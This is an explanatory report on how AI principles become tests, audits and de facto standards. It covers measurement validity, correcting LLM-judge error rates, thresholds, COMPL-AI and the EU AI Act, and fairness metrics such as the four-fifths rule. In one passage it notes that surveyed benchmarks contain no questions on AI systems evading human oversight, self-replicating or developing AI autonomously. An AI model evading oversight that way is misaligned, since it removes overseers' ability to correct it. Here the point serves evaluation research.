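# Testing and Assurance as De Facto Standards for AI

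## What principles, standards, tests, audits and assurance are

An AI principle is a general statement of value, such as "hiring tools should be fair", that includes no method for checking whether it is met. To check a particular hiring tool, an inspector needs to know what to count and what count is acceptable. She could count all the applicants the tool rejects from each ethnic group, or only the well-qualified ones, and the tool may look fair on one count and unfair on the other.

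In established industries, an inspector can often consult a formal standard, a document that experts have agreed on and a recognised body has approved. For AI, such documents are often late, broad or missing. Developers, buyers and governments have filled part of the gap with benchmarks, audits, certificates and evaluation tools, and they treat some of these as standards even though no standards body has adopted them.

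### Where AI principles came from

Companies, governments and universities wrote many sets of AI principles in the late 2010s. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 70 such documents in three years, including ones from Google, IBM and an expert group of the European Commission. On 22 May 2019, all 36 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and six other countries adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which has five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy. By its 2024 revision, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed it, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

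The lists resemble one another. Three days after the OECD's announcement, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, backed by the Chinese science ministry, published fifteen principles, which Morley and colleagues found strikingly close to the Western ones. They also cite Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's review of 84 documents. No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half.

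Loose wording probably made agreement easier. The OECD defines five terms at the start of its Recommendation, including "AI system" and "stakeholders", but not fairness. Fairness appears between diversity and social justice in a list of values that the people who build and run AI should respect. The principle on robustness gives testers more to work with. Systems should function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse and in other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". Testers can infer that testing normal use alone is not enough, but the OECD does not specify how much risk is unreasonable.

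Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared AI development with medicine, which has long used a similar short list of principles. Medicine has four things that AI development lacks: a common aim with a duty to put the patient first, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods of turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

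The lack of methods for turning principles into requirements matters most for testing. Mittelstadt argues that fairness and dignity are "essentially contested concepts". Reasonable people interpret them differently, and the conflict becomes visible only when somebody turns the principle into a requirement. Nobody can deduce that requirement from the principle alone, because it also depends on the technology, the setting and local norms. Every stage of the translation therefore involves a value choice that needs its own justification, which wide agreement on the principle does not provide. For example, two employers can both commit to fairness while one requires equal pass rates for men and women and the other requires equal error rates, and neither can use the principle to prove the other wrong.

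Morley and colleagues still defend principles, though they grant that developers have a list of what AI should be and little help with how to build it. In a survey they cite, 79% of tech workers wanted practical resources for ethical questions. They call the consensus on principles fragile because the documents differ in their terms and have no legal force, but they regard a shared list as a necessary base for stating expectations and judging work. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that, where formal standards are missing, a company's internal auditors could use its own declared principles as their criteria and, before launch, work through the ways a system might fail to meet each one. This gives principles a practical use, but it doesn't answer Mittelstadt's point, because the company both chooses the principles and decides what counts as a failure.

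### Formal standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Documentary Standards*, describes a formal standard as a document that sets out an agreed way to carry out a technical process. Experts in the subject develop the standard, and a recognised professional organisation typically approves and publishes it. The Wi-Fi standards known as 802.11, for instance, specify the frequency ranges over which wireless networks should operate. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) identifies three features of NIST's description: a standard is technical, it rests on consensus, and the consensus depends on experts in the field and often on a recognised body that gives it legitimacy.

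Approval does not make a standard compulsory. Most standards are voluntary, and NIST mostly issues guidance that other organisations can choose to adopt. Standards bodies publish both requirements, which use "shall" and "shall not", and less strict guidelines, which use "should" or "may". Following a guideline does not count as compliance, because guidelines set no requirements.

The OECD uses "standard" more loosely when it calls its Recommendation the first intergovernmental "standard" on AI, meaning a norm that governments have endorsed. The Recommendation is a set of principles by NIST's description, because it contains no agreed way of carrying out a technical process.

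In *Role of Standards* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, described a "dearth" of consensus standards for evaluating AI systems. It also noted that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) usually need about three years to take a standard from proposal to publication. Some documents now exist, including ISO/IEC specification 12791 (2024), which covers ways to measure and treat bias in AI systems. But *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) points out that the specification does not deal specifically with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so its use for them is uncertain.

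Delays in producing standards may ease with time, but the breadth of standards looks harder to fix. In a thesis on AI regulation, Gornet argues that standards bodies avoid hard value choices by staying at a high level, so their standards end up repeating the ethics charters they were supposed to make concrete. The NTIA is more sympathetic to a related practice, in which a standards body sets out how to measure a risk but declines to set a threshold, the score at which a result counts as acceptable. This keeps the standard useful as technology changes, and a committee of engineers may be the wrong group to settle a question of values. But compliance with such a standard doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. The inspector of the hiring tool could measure the risk without knowing what score the tool should fail at.

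### De facto standards

A de facto standard is a practice that many parties follow and rely on even though no law or standards body requires it. For example, Adobe's PDF was the usual format for printable documents before ISO approved a version of it in 2005. In AI, *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) gives the example of software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which became standards across the industry because developers kept using them.

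Roberts and Ziosi decided against a definition this wide for their own study because it covers too many kinds of document to analyse. But after interviewing 50 standards experts, they report that industry consortia and government institutes now publish guidance, benchmarks and technical reports that often function much like formal technical standards, and that this overlap is one reason few firms adopt the formal ones.

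Their concern about breadth is fair, because if popularity were enough, every well-known test would be a standard. Under a stricter criterion, a practice is a de facto standard only if many parties use it, people who did not carry it out rely on its results, and anyone who departs from it has to explain why. A benchmark that dozens of laboratories run only to find faults in their own models does not qualify, because nobody else relies on the results. One bank's questionnaire for its software suppliers does not qualify either, however much the bank relies on the answers, because only that bank uses it. The need to explain departures is probably the most telling part, because if a developer can drop a test without anyone asking why, it was running the test only because others did.

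A practice can meet the criterion in one market but not in another, and a poor test can still meet it. People disagree about whether today's AI evaluations merit any comparison with standards, and Abdu and Jacobs are among those who doubt it.

### Tests, benchmarks, audits and assurance

An evaluation, or test, is a procedure that produces evidence about how an AI system behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation that uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule to compare systems. Because every system faces the same tasks, the scores are directly comparable along one dimension, but those fixed tasks leave out most of the setting in which anyone will use the system. Many evaluations are not benchmarks. For example, a hiring firm might pay three people to spend a week trying to get its AI tool to reveal applicants' personal data, which would produce evidence about the tool's behavior but no score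 to rank.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's official vocabulary, defines an audit as a process of gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. These requirements are the audit's criteria and must be in place before it begins. An auditor may use test results, read documents and examine how a firm works before reaching a finding.

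The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) has an example close to the inspector's problem. An outside auditor examines a company's tool for sifting job candidates and finds that it favours people who live in a certain area, which may introduce bias because addresses can track ethnicity, age or disability. The government breaks such a bias audit into four questions:

- What do "bias" and "fairness" mean in this context?
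- What processes does the organisation have for supporting fairness?
- With what methods and metrics does it measure bias?
- What result is acceptable, and is some bias acceptable?

The government lists formal documents that could help with each question. It lists the same two for the last two questions, and one of them is the ISO/IEC specification 12791. Roberts and Ziosi describe it as covering sources of bias, metrics and treatments, and they mention no pass mark. So the question of what is acceptable may not have a separate answer yet.

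Assurance, a term from accountancy, is the name for the whole activity. The UK government uses it to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, so a developer that tests a model but tells nobody the results has not provided assurance. The government also writes that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Taken literally, this means that an AI audit not based on an agreed standard is only advice, however careful the auditor.

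### Who makes the statement

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product, either directly or through a consultant acting on its behalf and under its control. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product. This is typically a buyer, but it can also be a consumer group or a regulator that protects users. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

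An attestation is an assessor's statement that a product meets the requirements. It is called a declaration when the provider issues it and a certification when a third party does. ISO/IEC have no term for a buyer's attestation, perhaps because a satisfied buyer can buy the product without issuing a statement. None of these statements is in itself a legal guarantee, and each covers only the products or characteristics within its stated scope.

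Accreditation is a third party's formal recognition that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. The United Kingdom's government has appointed one body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, to grant it. An accredited certifier may certify a hiring tool, but the accreditation applies to the certifier, so a vendor that advertises an "accredited" tool is misusing the word.

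### Standards for products and for organisations

A requirement can apply to a product or to the organisation behind it. Cihon separates product specifications, which cover areas such as robustness and fail-safe design, from process specifications, which shape how people research, develop and deploy AI. The UK government similarly distinguishes product and performance requirements, which set criteria and thresholds for a product, from standards for process, management and governance. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, classes ISO/IEC 42001 among management-system standards, which require organisations to establish roles for managing AI, among other things.

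Process standards and output standards support different conclusions. A vendor could earn a certificate for naming a person responsible for bias, keeping a register of risks and reviewing it every year, even while its hiring tool rejected qualified older applicants. The certificate would be accurate about the vendor's procedures, but a buyer would be wrong to treat it as evidence of how the tool performs. A good test result describes one version of the tool on one occasion, so a buyer who expects monthly updates has reason to ask how the vendor will check the next version. The NTIA found that leading writers on AI audits favour standards for both processes and outputs.

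### From principle to legal or commercial force

A principle can acquire practical force in five steps, although many practices stop partway and some skip a step. With the hiring tool they might run like this:

1. A government or an industry group adopts the principle that hiring tools should be fair.
2. Somebody chooses a concrete procedure to stand for fairness, such as comparing the share of men and of women whom the tool passes, and perhaps a threshold. This choice is the operationalisation of the concept, and the degree to which the procedure really measures fairness is its construct validity.
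3. An assessor applies the procedure to a particular tool and attests to the result, so that people who never saw the data can rely on it.
4. Other vendors copy the procedure, buyers begin to ask for it, and a vendor that uses a different one has to explain itself. The procedure is now a de facto standard.
5. A legislature, a large customer or an insurer attaches consequences to the result. Legislatures can do this with formal standards too, as under the EU AI Act, but a buyer can write any test it likes into a contract.

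## How a principle is turned into a measurement

Suppose a company adopts the principle that its customer-service chatbot must not demean users. Before testing the chatbot, someone has to decide what counts as demeaning, which conversations to try, who will judge the replies, how to add up the judgements and how many failures to accept. Each decision involves a value judgement, and the same chatbot can pass under one set of decisions and fail under another.

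### From a concept to a number

Social scientists have long faced similar decisions when measuring things like democracy or ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take a framework from political science and apply it to generative AI. It has four levels:

- The background concept is the full range of meanings that people attach to a term. For "demeaning", this runs from slurs to condescension.
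- The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which connects the term to things an observer can find in a reply.
- The measurement instruments are the tools and procedures that apply the definition, such as instructions for human raters, classifiers and scoring rules.
- The measurements are the labels or numbers that come out.

Four processes connect the levels. Systematization narrows the background concept to a definition, operationalization turns the definition into instruments, and application uses the instruments on a set of replies. In interrogation, evaluators check whether the results are valid and may revise the definition or the instruments.

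Wallach and colleagues use demeaning text as their running example. They begin with a definition that covers "dehumanizing or offensive associations" and threats to people's sense of security or dignity. Two raters could read that definition differently, so they narrow it to patterns that a rater can count, such as equating a social group with an animal, an object or a disease. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) includes another pattern, stigmatising a group as immoral, dangerous or deviant.

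These patterns all concern groups, but a customer-service assistant can also demean one person, for example by telling a confused customer that a child could follow the instructions. If the company counts condescension, it will also catch some replies that are merely brisk, but if it counts only the group patterns, it will miss much of what its customers would complain about. In choosing, the company decides whose sense of insult matters. Wallach and colleagues want the people affected to take part at this point, because they can argue about a written definition more easily than about a classifier. They might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

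According to Wallach and colleagues, AI developers often skip this step and go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both define a stereotype only at a high level, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to use their own judgement about, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts. The company would skip the same step if it asked a language model "Is this reply demeaning?" and counted the yeses, because it wouldn't know which definition of "demeaning" the count reflected.

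*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) had earlier traced many unfair outcomes to a mismatch between a concept and how it is measured. In US healthcare, for example, models are used to select patients with complex conditions for programmes that give them extra help. Many of these models use the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. But patients with poor access to care have lower costs than others with the same level of need. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average.

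Jacobs and Wallach also argue that many disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness are really disputes about values, and that the mathematics hides this from the people affected. This supports Mittelstadt's point that no requirement follows from a principle alone. But it also suggests that writing down the chosen meaning before anyone writes a formula would be a partial remedy.

### Prompts, judges and totals

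Once the company has a definition, it needs replies to examine. It could randomly sample last month's conversations to see what ordinary customers experience, or have testers try to provoke the assistant to show engineers where it fails. A 1% failure rate means something different in each case, so Wallach and colleagues ask evaluators to specify the population of outputs before sampling from it.

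A random sample also gives most weight to the most common kinds of customers. If few customers write in broken English, the company will learn little from the test about how the assistant treats them, and it has to decide whether to sample more of them.

Before an assistant launches, testers can't simply replay customers' messages from an older system, because what a customer writes next depends on the last reply. They can simulate customers, but then they need evidence that the simulated customers behave like real ones. Many tests avoid the problem by using only one question and one answer. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that most generative AI benchmarks work this way. Such a test would miss an assistant that turns sarcastic only after a customer's fifth complaint.

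The judge could be a linguist, a member of a group that the replies might demean, a crowdworker or a language model. Linguists are good at spotting the patterns, group members know how the words affect the group, and crowdworkers are probably the cheapest human judges but may need more training. When the judges disagree, the company has to choose whose reading to treat as correct. Any later accuracy figure for an automated judge depends on this choice, because it measures agreement with the chosen people.

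Evaluators also need a rule for calculating totals. In their 2025 paper, Wallach and colleagues count every occurrence of a pattern and add up the counts. A shorter version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), suggests a classifier that gives yes-or-no labels. Five insults in one reply and one insult in each of five replies both total five if evaluators count insults, but if they count replies that contain insults, the totals are one and five. An average can also hide who bears the harm. An overall rate of 1.3% could mean 0.5% for nine-tenths of customers and 8.5% for the remaining tenth.

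### Whether the test measures the concept

Evaluators use several kinds of validity to check a test like this. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, define the main ones, which apply to the assistant as follows:

- Content validity is the degree to which the test covers all the relevant cases. A test that looks only for slurs has little of it, because it omits condescension.
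- Criterion validity is the degree to which results agree with an outside standard that people already trust, such as a trained panel's ratings of the same replies.
- Predictive validity is a form of criterion validity and concerns later outcomes. If the test has it, versions of the assistant that score badly should draw more complaints next month.
- Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures the intended concept and not a neighbouring one. A judge that flags "we have refused your refund" may be measuring bad news.

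Authors use these terms differently. Jacobs and Wallach treat content and predictive validity as two of seven aspects of construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues keep them separate from it. Validity is a matter of degree under both schemes.

Validity also differs from reliability, which is the consistency of results when someone repeats the measurement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges, links systematic errors to validity and random errors to reliability. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score, calculated from pupils' test results, rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year, which suggests that the measure is unreliable. A language model judge that always mistakes slang for an insult has the opposite problem, because its results are consistent but not valid.

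How much evidence a test needs depends on what people claim from its results. Salaudeen and colleagues compare two claims about a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also solve textbook linear algebra problems needs little further evidence, while the claim that it reasons like a human expert needs a great deal. They also argue that an imperfect measurement can still support some claims, which is reasonable because nobody can build a new test for every claim. The company may not be able to show that its assistant "treats customers with dignity", but it may well be able to show how often replies to billing questions contained the patterns on its list.

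### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A language model is an attractive judge because it can read thousands of replies cheaply. Suppose it reads 1,000 replies and flags 40, or 4%, as demeaning. To interpret this figure, the company needs a calibration set, a separate group of replies that people have labelled. On that set, the judge might flag 80% of the replies that people labelled demeaning (its sensitivity) and pass 97% of those they labelled harmless (its specificity).

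The 4% mixes correct flags with false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from this relationship:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the assistant this is (0.04 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or about 1.3%. In whole replies, the figures are roughly these:

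| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Harmless | 30 | 957 | 987 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

About three-quarters of the judge's flags are false alarms, even though it correctly clears 97% of harmless replies, because harmless replies far outnumber harmful ones.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw figure from an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. For this judge, the raw figure goes from too high to too low at a true rate of about 13%. It also makes improvements look smaller. If the company halved the true rate from 2% to 1%, the flagged rate would fall only from about 4.5% to 3.8%.

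The correction has its own uncertainty, because the company has only estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the calibration set had 100 demeaning and 100 harmless replies, the 95% interval for the assistant would run from zero to about 5.3%. With 1,000 harmless replies instead of 100, it would still run from zero to about 3.6%. So the company can't say with much confidence that the rate is near 1.3%, and labelling more harmless replies would narrow the interval more than running the judge on thousands of new replies.

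*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies two further problems. If the judge is weak, sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, so the formula divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies small errors. Reusing one calibration set for several models assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on all of them. This assumption could fail if a new version of the assistant replaced open insults with sarcasm, because the judge might miss sarcasm more often.

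Researchers already use the correction on a large scale. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the model GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity was 96.8%. The study applied the correction to 65,704 pairs and listed its assumption that these rates were constant throughout as a limitation.

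### When a test finds no failures

Suppose instead that people read every reply in a test and find nothing demeaning. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

After 1,000 clean replies, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the assistant sends 100,000 replies a month, about 300 could be demeaning. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 clean replies.

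The trials also have to be independent. If testers reword fifty prompts twenty times each, they get 1,000 trials but much less information than 1,000 separate conversations would give. The people reading the replies may also miss failures. If they overlook one demeaning reply in five, the bound after 1,000 replies rises from 0.3% to about 0.4%. The bound applies only to the kind of conversation sampled, so a clean result on ordinary billing questions doesn't show how rare failures are when a customer is angry.

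### How much failure to accept

The company still needs a threshold. Schwartz and colleagues observe that benchmarks help people set minimum thresholds but rarely define "adequate" performance for a given policy. There are four common ways to choose one.

The company could set the required pass rate by comparing the assistant with a reference system, such as last year's version. This is easy to do and guards against decline, but it allows the old version's faults to persist. The company could instead check whether the assistant demeans customers more often than its staff do. That seems fair if the assistant replaces them, although one faulty assistant can demean far more people than one rude employee can. The company could also start from how much harm is tolerable. At 100,000 replies a month, a rate of 1.3% means 1,300 demeaning replies, and somebody has to decide whether this is too many.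 Finally, the company could follow custom and adopt the 99% pass rate that its competitors use, which may have no better justification than being a round number.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, combine several of these in software that checks systems against the EU AI Act. The Act requires "appropriate" robustness for high-risk systems and gives no number. Their threshold is the higher of two figures:

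threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated drop)

The baseline is the performance that the provider claims in its documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a suitable formal standard. If a provider claims that its system resists 92% of attacks, the tolerated drop is 3 points and the floor is 85%, the system must resist at least 89%. A provider that claims only 80% must still reach 85%. A lower claim makes the test easier, but the requirement never falls below the floor, so it matters a lot who sets the floor. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their thresholds currently rest on expert judgement. Their software records each number and its source so that an assessor can challenge it.

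More measurement can show how often the assistant demeans people, and perhaps how upset they are, but someone must still judge how much upset is worth accepting in return for faster service. Handling uncertainty also involves a choice. If the threshold is 2%, the assistant passes on its estimate of 1.3% but fails on its upper limit of 5.3%. A company that fears delaying a good product will prefer the estimate, while a customer who fears humiliation will prefer the upper limit.

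### COMPL-AI and the EU AI Act

Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI built COMPL-AI, an early attempt to turn a whole law, the EU AI Act, into tests for large language models. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) derives technical requirements from six ethical principles in the Act and attaches existing benchmarks to the requirements. For example, the principle of transparency leads to a requirement that a system disclose that it is an AI. To test this, the researchers ask a model yes-or-no questions in 74 scenarios, some of them misleading, and count how often it denies being human.

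The evaluation ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models and scored each from 0 to 1. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, with GPT-4 Turbo the highest. No model scored above 0.68 for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Small models did badly on robustness, and almost every model did well on avoiding toxic content.

Some scores reflect the tests more than the models. Every model scored 1 on protecting personal data, because the benchmark could not detect memorised data in any of them. Every model scored 0 on traceability, because none had a built-in watermark to mark its text as artificial. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate way to measure explainability, and no clear definition or benchmark for corrigibility, which in the Act concerns how easily people can correct or reverse a system's outcome. They derived no technical requirements for a model from the principle of human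 oversight. For interpretability, they tested whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, which they acknowledge covers only part of the requirement.

The paper combines the scores using simple averages, on the grounds that the Act does not rank its requirements. A simple average gives equal weight to each item, so the result depends on which items are averaged. Averaging over principles gives GPT-4 Turbo 0.84, while averaging over individual requirements gives it 0.81. Yi-34B ranks just ahead of Mixtral-8x7B under the first method and just behind it under the second.

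None of these scores shows that a model complies with the Act. Guldimann and colleagues write that they can't draw such conclusions until compliance standards exist, and that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software. INSAIT was less careful when it later announced "significant compliance gaps" in smaller models derived from DeepSeek, after a study with LatticeFlow. Tech Monitor's *LatticeFlow AI introduces EU compliance evaluation framework for generative AI* reported that the European Commission's spokesperson welcomed the suite at its launch, but this did not make it a standard.

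The developers have since rebuilt the suite on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and have been replacing benchmarks that are now too easy for the best models. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, even on the same benchmark, according to the project page, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI). The page also lists support for the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as a goal.

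That code may be harder to cover with public benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the capabilities and tendencies that the code lists. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. This is a serious gap in content validity, though only for these six benchmarks. They include two specialised safety tests, BBQ and TruthfulQA, but not SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use.

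*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) found that many online checkers help users classify a system under the Act but stop where compliance starts to require a lot of evidence. Paul and Nandy's software goes further and runs 43 automatic checks. On two company systems, it found the same 12 problems as a manual expert audit, and it cut the work on one of the systems from 72 hours to 18. Two systems are a small sample, and some of the checks need careful interpretation. One check passes a system if eight features of its replies, such as how cautious the advice is, show no statistically significant difference between demographic groups. A provider that runs fewer prompts is less likely to find a significant difference, so its system is more likely to pass.

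### What the translation contributes

Turning a principle into a test is useful even when the test is imperfect. It makes assumptions explicit, so a reader of COMPL-AI can see that it uses calibration as a proxy for interpretability and can object. Other people can repeat the test if the company keeps the prompts, the judge and the scoring rules. They can also compare two assistants, or two versions of one, as long as the procedure stays the same.

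It also helps people find out what they disagree about. Suppose the company says its assistant passes and a disability group says it fails. They may have different definitions of demeaning, in which case better statistics won't help. If they share a definition but doubt the judge's accuracy, they can label more replies together. If they agree on the definition, the prompts, the judge and the rate, but not on whether 1.3% is acceptable, they can stop testing and argue about the threshold.

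## Fairness: selection rates, error rates and bias audits

People who test AI systems usually have little guidance on what threshold to use, but US regulators set one for hiring in 1978. They told employers to compare the rates at which they selected applicants from different groups, and treated any rate below four-fifths of the highest as a warning sign. Auditors and software developers now apply the same comparison to AI systems, often as a general test of fairness, though the regulators did not intend it as one.

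### The four-fifths rule

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a hiring requirement can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The requirement is unlawful if it screens out Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones and the employer can't show that it is related to the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact or adverse impact.

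Regulators then needed a quick way to find cases worth investigating. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other agencies published one in August 1978, in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. It uses two simple calculations:

selection rate = number selected from a group / number of applicants from that group

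impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

Under the four-fifths rule in the EEOC's *Information on impact*, a part of the employee selection guidelines, agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of questions and answers, gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by the first gives impact ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so the rule flags only the result for American Indian applicants.

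A low ratio starts an inquiry in which the employer can offer evidence that its procedure is valid, such as data linking test scores to job performance. Other evidence may still prove discrimination even when the ratio is high. The EEOC called the rule a "rule of thumb" for keeping agencies' attention on serious discrepancies, and denied that it tolerated discrimination of up to 20%.

The four-fifths rule nevertheless gave employers a number to aim for. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as a convention ingrained in hiring, which employers and developers try to meet to avoid scrutiny. *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (Feldman et al., 2015) used the 0.80 threshold to define disparate impact for classification software in general, and developers later built the ratio into popular fairness toolkits. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna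 and Chen, 2022) objects that this treats one part of a legal inquiry as the whole. A bank can now run a toolkit on its loan model and compare the result with 0.80, although the 1978 guidelines cover only employment.

### Small and large numbers of applicants

The impact ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so it can disagree with a test of statistical significance, which estimates how easily chance could produce a difference. For two groups with selection rates r₁ and r₂ and n₁ and n₂ applicants, the usual test is:

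z = (r₁ − r₂) / √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r is the selection rate for both groups together. A difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Two invented employers show how the measures can come apart:

| | Smaller employer | Larger employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 60 of 200 (30%) | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) |
| Women selected | 21 of 100 (21%) | 4,800 of 10,000 (48%) |
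| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| z | 1.66 | 2.83 |

The smaller employer fails the four-fifths rule, but chance could plausibly explain the gap, and selecting three more women would have raised the ratio to 0.80. The larger employer passes easily, even though chance alone would produce a gap as large as its own only about once in 200 times. If it had selected women at the men's rate, it would have selected 200 more.

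The guidelines allow agencies to find adverse impact in a small difference in selection rates if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and to disregard a larger one that rests on small numbers. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a selection-rate ratio of 0.75. If it had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black selection rate would have been higher. Agencies would not act on those figures alone, but they might if the pattern continued.

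The agencies had a good reason for not relying mainly on significance tests, which often miss even a large real difference when the sample is small. A firm with thirty applicants a year could treat women much worse than men for a long time before the difference became statistically significant.

High pass rates can also hide a difference in rejection rates. In an EEOC example, a rule against hiring people with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. Their pass rates are 90% and 96%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.94, but the Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact. The impact ratio of an AI screening tool therefore depends on where the employer sets the cut-off, and a tool that looks fair when it passes 90% of applicants may not look fair when it passes 10%.

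### Equal selection, equal errors and calibration

The impact ratio uses no information about who could do the job. Its ideal is demographic parity, which means that the tool selects the same proportion of every group. Two other common definitions of fairness take qualifications into account:

- Equal error rates mean that the tool makes mistakes equally often in each group. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool passes, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects.
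- Calibration means that a score has the same meaning for each group. If 100 men and 100 women score 7 out of 10, about as many of the men as of the women should turn out to be qualified. For a tool that only passes or rejects people, the nearest equivalent is an equal positive predictive value (PPV), the share of passed applicants who are qualified.

A system cannot always meet all of these criteria at once. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that equal predictive values and equal error rates conflict when groups have different base rates. In hiring, the base rate is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified.

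The proof takes a few lines. In a group with base rate p, the tool correctly passes a share p × (1 − FNR) of all applicants. For each of these, it also passes (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified applicants. Multiplying the two gives the share of all applicants who are unqualified and pass. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who are unqualified, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

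If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, they can have the same FPR only if p is also the same. The practical exception is a tool that never passes an unqualified applicant. Here is the result for two groups of 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants passed | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants passed | 100 | 40 |
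| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| FNR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

A pass is equally good evidence of ability in both groups, and qualified applicants have the same chance of passing in either group. But an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to pass as one from group B. The impact ratio is 0.40, far below the four-fifths threshold. To equalise the selection rates at 50%, the vendor would have to pass 500 people from group B, of whom at most 200 are qualified. To equalise them at 20%, it would have to turn away at least 300 qualified people from group A.

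A similar conflict had already caused a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants with the same label reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rates of the two groups differed.

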